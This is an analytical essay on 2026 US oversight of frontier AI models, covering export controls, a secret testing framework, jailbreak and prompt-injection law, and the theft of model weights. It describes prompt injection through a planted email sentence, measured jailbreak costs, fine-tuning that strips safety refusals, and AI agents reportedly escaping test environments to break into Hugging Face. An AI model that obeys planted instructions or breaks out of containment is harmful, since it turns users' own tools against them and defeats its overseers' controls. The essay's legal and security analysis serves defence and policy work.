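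Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so within hours of the order restricting foreign access, it switched both models off for everyone. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* reports that, according to the company, the government gave it no specific details of the security concern. Press reports suggested that another company had told senior officials about a way around the models' safeguards.

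Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds the letter cited. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when an export might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Officials can impose this requirement through a confidential letter to a single company.

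Both grounds fit poorly. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the letter covered a nurse in Norway as well as a spy in Moscow. The department also had to treat using a model over the internet as an export. Mayer Brown notes that the department had taken the opposite view of remote access to software in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014. Congress was still considering a bill to let the department control such access, which suggests that the department lacked that power.

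The department could answer that access to a model gives away its technology, because foreign laboratories can copy the model's abilities from its replies. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that an engineer can also, with effort, work out an ordinary program's design from the version that runs on a computer, yet showing that version to a foreigner in the United States is not an export under the rules. This is a sound reading of the rules, but the danger is real. In April the White House accused Chinese laboratories of sending millions of queries to American models to copy them. That danger is a much better reason to limit mass querying than to ban a foreign employee from asking a single question.

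The department eased the directive in stages. On 26 June it exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos, but not for Fable. It ended the directive on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it. Digital Policy Alert and Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) both give the 30 June date.

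Critics objected to the procedure at least as much as to the result. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because officials had no formal test or agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous to release. The decision also disrupted customers who had already built the models into their work. An EU authority could have acted just as quickly in the same emergency, but it would have had to state its grounds and hear Anthropic soon afterwards.

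The directive was harder to challenge in American courts than an ordinary product recall would have been, because Congress exempted most export control decisions from the statute that companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, still sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. The directive ended a week later, so the court may never have to decide whether access to a model is an export.

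The episode is weaker evidence against the NSA's process, which was not yet running. Commerce has only a consulting role under Executive Order 14409. Officials who already had an agreed test might have found the flaw before Fable went on sale, or decided it was too minor to act on.

### Requests that work like permits

On 26 June OpenAI announced its next model, GPT-5.6, but released it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company said the government had requested the limited release and described it as a short-term step. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

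Some critics saw this as a de facto licence. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had made that argument by the day of OpenAI's announcement, and the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* made it at length in August. The first organisation is a right-leaning technology think tank and the second has close ties to the Democrats, and they agree on little else. Both point to the sequence of events, in which one company lost access to its own market and another accepted a request two weeks later.

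CNBC reported in July that the government had begun to dictate which organisations could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. In a reprint of that report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a White House official disputes this, saying that the government does not approve private companies' releases.

Both accounts can be accurate. Even if no official has to approve a release, a developer may hold it back if it expects trouble for going ahead without approval. OpenAI may also have agreed with the government that a few weeks with trusted partners would make the launch safer, and nobody outside the talks can tell how much fear of an export order mattered. Whether the government refuses a licence or makes a request matters for accountability, because a company can challenge a refusal in court but has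 nothing to challenge once it has agreed to a request.

### The framework since August

The administration met its deadline. On 3 August the White House announced it had finished the voluntary framework but did not disclose the document, the measures used in testing or when companies would start using the framework, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported the same day that the White House would not say who had seen it.

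Staff from Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google reportedly discussed with officials how to run the tests. CADE Project's *White House finalises voluntary AI hacking tests for frontier models* adds that the White House did not confirm which companies would take part or whether any had agreed to submit a model. The White House was still deciding what NIST and CISA would do.

The framework reportedly excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that this exclusion will become hard to justify if open models catch up with closed ones at hacking. A developer cannot take back weights it has released, so testing before release would matter more for open models than for the models the framework reportedly covers.

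In September a coalition of groups from the left and the right called for the framework to be published. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy favours the big companies, which have read the rules, over open-source developers, most of whom were not invited to the preview. A start-up has to guess whether its next model will be covered. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and on 13 October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, adds that outsiders do not know whether the framework lets developers share models with foreign governments. If it does not, the UK institute could lose early access to American models.

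### Critical infrastructure and test environments

A proposal from August 2026 would make AI a critical infrastructure sector and give CISA a larger role as its lead agency. Each of the sixteen existing sectors, such as energy and banking, has a lead agency that assesses risks, shares warnings about threats and helps coordinate responses to incidents. Developers would probably form a council for dealing with the government and a centre for exchanging information about attacks.

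Designating AI as critical infrastructure would not by itself let CISA inspect a model or order a repair. The Department of Homeland Security gave election systems the same designation in January 2017, after Russian interference in the presidential election. Several state officials feared a federal takeover of elections, but the states kept control and received security scans, warnings and a centre for sharing information. The federal government can also withdraw such support, as it did when it stopped funding the centre in 2025.

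AI companies might notice the change most in incident reporting. CIRCIA's draft rule would already cover large AI developers, so making AI a separate sector would matter more for smaller firms, if CISA wrote criteria that included them.

In October 2026 CISA and the NSA also issued guidance on test environments, the isolated machines on which developers let a model attempt dangerous tasks. OpenAI's agents had escaped from such environments in July and broken into Hugging Face. Securing test environments is closer to the agencies' usual expertise, because engineers contain a model with many of the same measures they use against intruders, such as separating networks, limiting which passwords a program can reach and recording what it does. A product regulator would need years to build up that knowledge. But the guidance is voluntary, and neither agency penalizes developers that ignore it.

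### The task force under the intelligence chief

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force". Five days earlier, six AI companies had signed a voluntary accord on safety practices at the White House (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). The task force reports to the president and his chief of staff and will consult consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

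The task force's membership is broader than its leadership suggests. It includes the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, as well as the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Clayton himself used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force is concentrating on using current law to get AI companies to behave responsibly. That could include the FTC's powers against unfair and deceptive business practices, which the agency uses publicly and companies can contest in court. But a task force has no powers of its own, so the effect depends largely on which member agency acts.

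### What security agencies know

Supporters of oversight by security agencies first point to the agencies' access to classified intelligence. Suppose the NSA learns from an intercepted message that a foreign service has bribed an engineer at an AI company to steal a model. It can warn the company that day, whereas a product regulator might learn of the theft only after the model has turned up abroad. The agencies also know how state attackers work, so they can judge whether a model would help those attackers do anything they can't already do. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) defends the executive order on similar grounds, as an "early look" that makes the government more aware of security risks.

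Security agencies' other advantage is speed. A dangerous hacking ability can spread within days of a release, while the EU's technical standards for high-risk AI have taken years. However, officials issued the Mythos directive quickly partly because they skipped the steps that might have shown them a narrower remedy, and they spent the next 18 days undoing the directive.

A civilian regulator could also receive intelligence without belonging to an intelligence agency. Its staff with security clearances could read a classified warning and act on it under public rules. Aviation authorities already do something similar when they close airspace because of a threat whose source they cannot reveal. This arrangement works less well when the evidence would show how the intelligence agency got it, because intelligence officers will then share as little as possible.

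### Secrecy, scope and self-interest

A developer cannot design a model to meet classified criteria it is not allowed to read, and most engineers at AI companies have no security clearance. Voters cannot judge the criteria either. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of an administration that secretly names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner shortly before an election and leaves out the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the secrecy would make it hard to detect.

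Officials have a good reason to keep the test questions secret, because a developer could train its model to do badly on a published benchmark and attackers could use the tasks as a list of worthwhile targets. That does not justify hiding everything else. The government could publish which abilities it tests, what result makes a model "covered", how long a decision takes and how many models it has examined. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) calls for verifiable evidence instead of faith in institutions, and the same standard should apply to the testers as well as the companies.

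The lack of an appeal is also easier to fix than it may seem. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell its wind farm projects near a naval training site in Oregon. A federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that the government should first have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it respond. The court did not require the government to reveal secrets or let Ralls keep the wind farms. Congress could give AI developers the same protection. The Center for American Progress goes further and wants mandatory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a way for Congress to override restrictions on a model.

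Security agencies also focus on a narrow set of AI risks. The NSA's benchmark covers hacking, and other agencies worry mainly about biological and chemical weapons. A model that gives thousands of parents bad advice about a child's fever would not be "covered" if it were poor at hacking. The usual reply is that specialists work better with a limited task, and that consumer protection agencies can deal with other harms. This is convincing in the EU, where the AI Office and national authorities have the power to do so. But the United States has no federal law on the safety of AI models, so much of this work falls to state law and private lawsuits.

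Concerns about conflicts of interest are harder to answer, because the agencies that judge these models also want to use them. NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum issued alongside the executive order, directs the military to adopt AI faster. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which in February designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company refused to drop contract limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. A federal judge found the designation unconstitutional. Some observers wondered whether the dispute had influenced the Mythos directive, but allies of the administration deny that it did. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that any regulatory choke point will eventually become a political tool for whoever holds office.

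The NSA has faced a similar conflict over ordinary software. It reportedly exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years and told Microsoft only after someone had stolen the tool it used to do so. In May 2017, criminals used that tool to spread the WannaCry malware, which disrupted at least 80 NHS trusts in England. An agency that finds a model unusually good at breaking into foreign networks would face the same conflict, and it may be tempted to delay the model's public release while using it itself.

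Defenders can reply that the NSA, as a user, has a strong motive to test carefully because it does not want an unreliable model on its classified systems. That motive helps with finding faults that would hurt the NSA, but much less with deciding who else gets the model. OpenAI and others in the industry have argued that a civilian agency should run the evaluations. CAISI already works with the NSA's AI Security Center on testing, so moving the evaluations there would require fewer new staff than creating a new regulator. Transferring the decision on covered models from the NSA director to an official who does not need the models would be a larger change.

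## Is a jailbreak a security vulnerability, a product defect or neither?

The Commerce Department issued its June directive against Fable 5 after hearing of a jailbreak, but people who knew the findings disagreed about whether they amounted to a jailbreak. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon had found prompts that led the model to point out several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic called this a minor bypass that gave access only to routine defensive work. Ma (2026) reports in *‘It’s not a jailbreak’* that a cybersecurity chief executive rejected the term "jailbreak" altogether.

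If a jailbreak counts as a security vulnerability, the developer may have to report it within 24 hours, and the person who used it may have committed a crime. If it counts as a product defect, the developer may have to redesign the model and compensate anyone who was hurt. Most jailbreaks are closer to product defects. Prompt injection, a related attack in which an outsider tricks somebody else's AI assistant, is much closer to an ordinary security vulnerability.

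### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A customer who jailbreaks a chatbot to get a poison recipe has not been deceived, and the likely victim is someone else.

In prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material the model will read. Suppose an accountant asks an AI assistant to summarise her unread email, and one message contains a hidden sentence telling the assistant to forward her bank statements to an outside address. The assistant may comply, because a language model receives her request and the email as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell instructions from content. Khanna's *Ignore Prior Instructions* describes planted instructions that security researchers have documented, including directions for a $5,000 payment and commands to delete backups.

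Many writers use the same name for jailbreaking and prompt injection. OWASP, a nonprofit that ranks software security risks, treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, and some lawyers call a user's own jailbreak "prompt injection". Lawyers need to distinguish the two because prompt injection can harm the user, as when an accountant loses her bank statements, while a customer who jailbreaks a model gets exactly what he asked for.

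### Typing text "without authorization"

The part of the CFAA most likely to apply to a jailbreaker makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorization or beyond what was authorized. A chatbot's server is a computer under the statute, and a jailbreaker acts intentionally. The dispute is about authorization, since a paying customer has permission to type text into the chatbot and has done nothing else.

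The Supreme Court narrowed this requirement in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. His department forbade such searches, but his login gave him access to the database. The court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, despite his bad motive. It described the test as a "gates-up-or-down" inquiry, in which a person either can or cannot enter a particular area of a computer.

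In *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, Kilovaty (2024) argues that jailbreaking can break the law. In his view, a model's content restrictions are a gate made of code, and a user who deliberately gets around them enters an area the developer has closed. He compares jailbreaking to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the website runs them. SQL injection also involves only typing text, and the legal scholar Orin Kerr considers it unauthorized and illegal.

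The comparison with SQL injection shows that someone can hack a system by typing text, but the two attackers obtain different things. Someone who uses SQL injection may read other customers' records. A jailbreaker uses the same model on the same server as every other customer, and the model writes the poison recipe on request. Kilovaty replies that the CFAA covers information whether the computer stored it or generated it. That may be the right reading of "information", but the court in *Van Buren* also looked for an area of the computer that was off limits to the user, and such an area is hard to identify in a language model.

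Kerr also distinguishes real barriers from speed bumps, and argues that only someone who gets past a real barrier commits a computer crime. Some safeguards now look more like barriers than they did when Kilovaty wrote. Anthropic, for example, runs classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block the main model's answer if it looks dangerous. A judge could more easily see a barrier in a separate program than in a model's trained tendency to refuse. But classifiers make mistakes, so a customer can't tell from a refusal whether the developer meant to block the subject or the classifier blocked the question in error. A gardener who rewords a blocked question about pesticides will probably assume it was an error.

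A further problem, which Kilovaty acknowledges, is that punishment under the CFAA depends partly on the monetary value of the information. The offence can become a felony if the information is worth more than $5,000. Prosecutors can apply that threshold to a stolen customer list, but the danger of a poison recipe has little to do with its price.

European law leads to a similar dispute. The EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to punish access "without right" when someone gains it by infringing a security measure. A jailbreaker may well infringe a security measure, but one who is a customer with a valid account has a right to access the system.

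Companies that sue over bypassed safeguards have had grounds besides the bypass itself. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group in a Virginia federal court for selling a tool that produced forbidden images with Microsoft's AI service, and the court let Microsoft seize a website the group used. According to Microsoft, the group used stolen customer keys, which would make the access unauthorized even if a content filter is not a gate. In February 2025 OpenEvidence, which makes a chatbot for doctors, sued its competitor Pathway Medical for allegedly prompting the chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions. The suit included a CFAA claim, but it also alleged that someone at Pathway had posed as a medical professional to get access. A case about an honest account holder who only typed text would better test Kilovaty's argument.

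### Prompt injection and the anti-hacking statute

Khanna argues that the CFAA also fails to cover prompt injection. The attacker writes on their own web page or in their own email, which they are free to do. The assistant then opens the user's files with the user's permission. On a strict reading of *Van Buren*, nobody has accessed any part of a computer that was off limits to them.

That gap is probably smaller than Khanna suggests. Another part of the CFAA punishes anyone who knowingly causes the transmission of a "program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally damages a computer without authorization. It does not require access. Khanna questions whether ordinary language counts, but "information" is broad, and a sentence that makes an assistant delete backups has the same effect as a malicious command.

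If the assistant only copies data, prosecutors may struggle to show damage. They could turn to a general federal rule that punishes anyone who wilfully causes someone else to do a criminal act as if they had done it themselves. Opening the accountant's mailbox without her permission would plainly be unauthorized access, and using her assistant to do it should not make the attacker innocent. A defence lawyer could argue, though, that the rule does not cover acts by software.

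The company that built the assistant may also be at fault. In 2003 the FTC settled with the clothing company Guess over its failure to protect customers' data against SQL injection, by then a well-known attack. Khanna wants a similar duty of reasonable care for companies that deploy AI agents. This would apply product law's concern with careful design to an attack that cybersecurity law already covers.

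### Actively exploited vulnerabilities

The CRA defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness in a product that a cyber threat can exploit. EU law defines a cyber threat as anything that could harm computer systems, their users or other people, so a jailbreak that helps someone poison another person might qualify as a vulnerability.

The 24-hour reporting duty is narrower because it applies only to actively exploited vulnerabilities. A vulnerability qualifies only if the manufacturer has reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it in a system without the owner's permission. Whether a jailbreak qualifies depends largely on who is typing and who owns the computer, as three examples show.

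| Situation | Malicious actor? | Without the system owner's permission? |
|---|---|---|
| A customer jailbreaks a chatbot on the developer's servers | Depends on the customer's purpose | Arguably yes, if the developer allows use but forbids bypassing refusals |
| A user jailbreaks a downloaded model on their own laptop | Depends on the user's purpose | No, because the user owns the system |
| An outsider plants instructions in the accountant's email | Yes | Yes |

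A developer would find the test of purpose hard to apply to jailbreaks, because customers with different purposes could have conversations that look identical. If a thousand customers get past the same refusal, most may be curious, a few may be writing thrillers and one may be planning a murder. The CRA's preamble also describes active exploitation as causing a security breach that affects users or other people, and harmful instructions in the customer's own chat window hardly fit that description.

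Regulators also have a good practical reason to read "vulnerability" more narrowly under the CRA. From December 2027, manufacturers must not sell products with known exploitable vulnerabilities, subject to their risk assessment. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found vulnerabilities in the safeguards of every system the institute had tested. If each of these counted, manufacturers would struggle to keep any chatbot app on sale.

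The CRA may not apply to a chatbot if customers reach it only over the internet. Orrick notes that the Commission's guidance distinguishes software products from the "mere remote provision of services". A remote server comes under the CRA only if it processes data for a product, the product could not perform one of its functions without it, and the product's manufacturer designed the server's software or takes responsibility for its development. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE had pressed for a similar limit in *Towards clear guidance for remote data processing solutions under the CRA* (2025).

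ChatGPT's phone app should meet these conditions, because OpenAI makes both the app and the model behind it. The same model used in a browser probably does not, because OpenAI has supplied no separate product. A bank's app that uses OpenAI's model is a less certain case, because the bank did not design the model. The same jailbreak could therefore fall under the CRA on a phone but not in a browser, even though the weakness and the danger are the same.

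### How security engineers classify them

OpenAI assigns CVE numbers, the catalogue numbers for security flaws, to technical flaws in its products that compromise confidentiality, integrity or availability. Its November 2025 policy excludes jailbreaks and false statements by a model (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI also generally does not assign the numbers to flaws on its servers, where customers have no update to install. It encourages people to report safety problems through separate channels.

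The chipmaker NVIDIA defends a similar position in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*. It argues that a jailbroken model is working as trained, so the fault lies with the application that failed to detect or limit hostile requests. It adds that almost every model is open to such attacks, so giving one model a CVE number would not help its users fix anything. NVIDIA allows a possible exception for a model with a backdoor planted through poisoned training data, because the damage is in one identifiable set of weights.

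NVIDIA has a point about the catalogue, but "working as trained" is a poor defence of the model itself. A car that works as designed still has a design defect if its fuel tank ruptures in minor collisions.

Security catalogues already include prompt injection. The *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists the types of mistake that lead to vulnerabilities, and the copy published by the incident response centre CIRCL shows 29 numbered vulnerabilities under prompt injection. One of them affected GitLab, a platform for storing and developing code. CIRCL lists the affected versions, so a company running version 17.7.3 can see that it needs to upgrade to 17.7.4.

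Application makers can often limit prompt injection without changing the model. For instance, the accountant's assistant could ask for her approval before sending anything to a new address. The planted sentence might still influence the model, but her bank statements would not go to a new address unless she agreed. The volunteers and officials who run the CVE programme seem to take the same view. At an October 2025 meeting of the CVE Board (2025), its AI working group presented a draft guide to assigning CVE numbers and stressed that most problems arise in applications rather than in models.

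### Why patches work poorly

A developer cannot patch a jailbreak like an ordinary software flaw, because refusing is a learned behaviour and there is no faulty line of code to correct. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure applies only to the reported technique, and the attempts the classifier misses still matter because attackers can try repeatedly. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming work.

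A classifier that stops more dangerous requests will usually block more harmless ones too. For example, imagine a chatbot that receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous, and a classifier that blocks any request whose danger score is above a threshold. With a high threshold, it might stop 90 of the dangerous requests and 1,000 harmless ones. With a lower threshold, it might stop 98 dangerous requests but 30,000 harmless ones. Choosing the threshold is a design decision, much like choosing how sensitive to make a smoke alarm. Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, and gave Fable 5 a larger margin than any of its earlier models.

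Developers do not expect to prevent every jailbreak. Anthropic says it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to them, and Khanna quotes a similar admission by OpenAI about prompt injection. Resilient Cyber adds that Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, proved in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. The proof shows that some prompt will always get through, but not how much time or money an attacker needs to find it. A duty to make jailbreaks slow or expensive is therefore more realistic than a duty to eliminate them.

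### How much a jailbreak costs

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its experts need to break a model's safeguards. For some kinds of dangerous request, it found a 40-fold difference in effort between two models released six months apart. Davies (2025), who leads the institute's red team (a group that simulates attacks), reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that the time rose from 10 minutes to about seven hours for some models. In May 2026 the team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

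Progress against jailbreaks has been uneven. Davies reports that testers needed five hours to get help with biological misuse but only 10 minutes to get other harmful content, probably because developers concentrate on the worst dangers. Models with downloadable weights were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. More capable models were not much safer, since general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack.

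*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates how many dollars an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one area. FAR.AI's researchers broke known jailbreaks into building blocks and wrote software to recombine them. They then sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models, asking for help with chemical, biological, cyber and other attacks. The estimate assumes that the attacker has the same software.

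| Model | Developer | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | $58 across all areas; $24 for cyberattacks alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | Under $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | None found; probably more than $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | None found; probably more than $14,000 |

These figures are for an attacker with little skill. For some models, expert help increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. FAR.AI also held back some attacks, so even the two strongest models may be easier to break than the table suggests. FAR.AI's result is consistent with Anthropic's report in June that government, outside and internal testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak.

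The costs of the weakest models matter most for public safety, because an attacker can choose which one to use.

### Jailbreaks as design defects

FAR.AI's comparison could help someone who sues over a jailbreak. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) says most American courts judge a design by weighing its risks against its usefulness. Under a stricter test, which fewer courts use, the injured person must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk and kept the product's benefits. FAR.AI says that defences already exist for every weakness it found and that other developers use them. A lawyer suing the maker of a model that costs $58 to break could present a competitor's safeguards as the alternative design.

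The maker could reply that those safeguards block too many harmless requests, and a jury would have to weigh the lost usefulness against the prevented harm. Suing the maker of one of the strongest models would be much harder, because product law does not require perfect safeguards and there may be no safer design to point to.

The injured person must also show that the jailbreak contributed to the harm. If a poisoner could have found the same recipe in a library, the developer will argue that its chatbot made no difference. Anthropic and its partners apply similar reasoning in their draft severity scale for hacking-related jailbreaks. The scale runs from 0 to 4 and is based on four things: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0, regardless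 of the other three factors.

Anthropic gives the example of the 2021 flaw in a logging tool that thousands of companies used. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before anyone knew of it would have been serious. Today the same jailbreak would score 0, because every security scanner detects the flaw. Scoring jailbreaks this way is sensible for deciding which to deal with first. But if every developer excuses its weak safeguards by pointing to its competitors' models, no developer has to improve them.

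### The user broke the terms

Developers forbid jailbreaking in their terms of use, which gives them another defence. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California. The company answered in November that the boy misused ChatGPT and that its terms prohibit users from bypassing safeguards. His parents allege that ChatGPT itself told him how to frame his questions so that it could answer them. If a jury believes that, OpenAI will have difficulty putting all the blame on the user.

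Misuse is generally a strong defence in American product law only if the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. A developer that pays people to find jailbreaks cannot easily call jailbreaking unforeseeable. The user's conduct may still reduce the compensation. The terms of use matter less if a jailbreaker injures a stranger, who never agreed to them. The developer would argue instead that the jailbreaker's crime was the real cause of the injury. This argument often succeeds for ordinary goods, such as a kitchen knife, but it is less convincing when the developer installed a safeguard to prevent that crime.

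Sharkey supports a broader duty with a Supreme Court case about equipment for Navy ships. The court held in 2019 that manufacturers who had delivered equipment without asbestos parts could still have a duty to warn of the danger from the asbestos parts the Navy added later. Sharkey suggests that the maker of an image generator might likewise have to warn or add safeguards after learning that users are retraining the generator on child abuse material. However, the court relied on the fact that the Navy's equipment needed the added parts to work, and a chatbot works without a jailbreak.

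### Which law should apply

Cybersecurity law is the natural choice for prompt injection, because an outsider turns a user's own software against them. The application's maker should report and repair the vulnerability like any other, and product liability can cover the losses of users the maker failed to protect. For jailbreaks by users, product law is the better starting point because the developer decides how much abuse the model must withstand. Prosecutors can still use the CFAA against people who use stolen accounts to access a model, but they don't need it against a customer who uses a jailbroken chatbot to make a bomb, because making the bomb is already a crime.

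Neither cybersecurity law nor product law deals well with a dangerous jailbreak that has not yet hurt anyone. When FAR.AI jailbroke Grok 4.5 for $58, there was no injured person to sue xAI and no intruder to report. The EU's Code of Practice does cover this case, because its signatories, including xAI, promise to make their safeguards robust against jailbreaks.

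## Which law deals with the theft of a model?

Someone who steals a model's weights can use the whole model without the developer, while a jailbreaker only gets forbidden answers from a model the developer still controls. Anti-hacking and trade-secret law cover the theft of weights fairly well, whether an outsider breaks in or an employee copies the files. They cover distillation much less well, because the copier only asks the model questions and trains another model on the answers. Product law offers little help in any of these cases.

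### What a thief gains

Many of a developer's safeguards, such as its classifiers and the systems that monitor conversations and close accounts, are separate programs on its servers. A thief who copies only the weights leaves these programs behind.

The model's own trained refusals do come with the weights, but the thief can train them away. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) did this to one of Meta's downloadable models for less than $200, after which it refused only about 1% of harmful requests in their tests. A frontier model is larger and would cost more to retrain, but the thief has to retrain it only once.

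The thief also needs a server with several expensive chips to run a frontier model, so the most likely buyers of stolen weights are companies, governments and well-funded criminals.

A developer can stop unauthorised use of a model on its own servers more easily than use of a stolen copy. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* describes a group of outsiders who got into Anthropic's restricted model. They reportedly gave it only simple tasks, such as making websites, so that Anthropic would not notice them and shut them out. They would have had no reason to be careful with a copy of the weights, because Anthropic could not have cut off their access to it.

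### Break-ins and dishonest staff

An outsider who breaks into a company's servers and copies the weights violates the CFAA. But an employee whose job includes opening the weight files may not violate it by copying them for a competitor, because under *Van Buren* this probably does not exceed their authorised access.

US trade-secret law makes it a crime to copy a company's valuable secrets without permission for someone else's benefit, even if the copier is an employee with a valid login. But the company must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. A speaker in FAR.AI's talk *Security* says that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own laptops, which a defence lawyer could cite as evidence that the company's measures were not reasonable.

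English law has a larger gap. A court held in the 1970s that a student who took an exam paper, read it and put it back had not stolen the information in it, because information is not property. Since 2023 it has been a crime to obtain trade secrets for a foreign power, but this does not cover an employee who sells weights to a British rival. Against such an employee, prosecutors would have to rely on the Computer Misuse Act or fraud law, and the developer could sue for breach of confidence.

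The best-known American prosecution over stolen AI secrets did not involve model weights, as far as the charges show. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential information to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. Ding was founding his own AI company in China at the time and told investors that he could build such a supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

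A jury convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. On 20 August the judge left the trade-secret counts in place but threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit China's government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble."

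Each trade-secret count carries up to ten years in prison. Ding received one day less than a year and must pay almost $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He was appealing his conviction in October (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

The case shows that prosecutors can punish a dishonest employee without proving a foreign plot. It is less reassuring about prevention, because Ding kept the files for more than a year before leaving Google, and someone who had stolen model weights could have sold them many times by then.

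American courts also have little power over anyone abroad who receives stolen files. Foley & Lardner's *The First Use of Economic Sanctions to Target Intellectual Property Theft* says the government first imposed sanctions for such theft in February 2026, under a law Congress had passed three years earlier. In October it sanctioned Ding's company, an investment firm and three related partnerships. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) says Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds. This could hurt a start-up looking for investors, though it doesn't recover the stolen files.

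### Two cases from October 2026

On 30 September OpenAI found a recording device behind a television in a conference room. The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, nine days later. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026).

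Prosecutors charged Alfozan with intercepting speech, which carries up to five years in prison. He pleaded not guilty (凤凰网, *OpenAI会议室窃听案*, 2026), and his trial is set for 20 January (Constantin, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*, 2026). A judge has since allowed his release on a $1 million bond. His lawyer said in a motion that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets (Bot Mutiny, *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room*, 2026).

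A law against secret recording suits these allegations better than a law about computers. Under such a law, prosecutors don't have to show that anyone in the room discussed a trade secret, or that the engineer meant to sell what he heard. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that someone can reveal a valuable training method in a brief conversation or on a visible screen. A rival that learns the method still has to train its own model, though, which it wouldn't have to do if it stole the weights.

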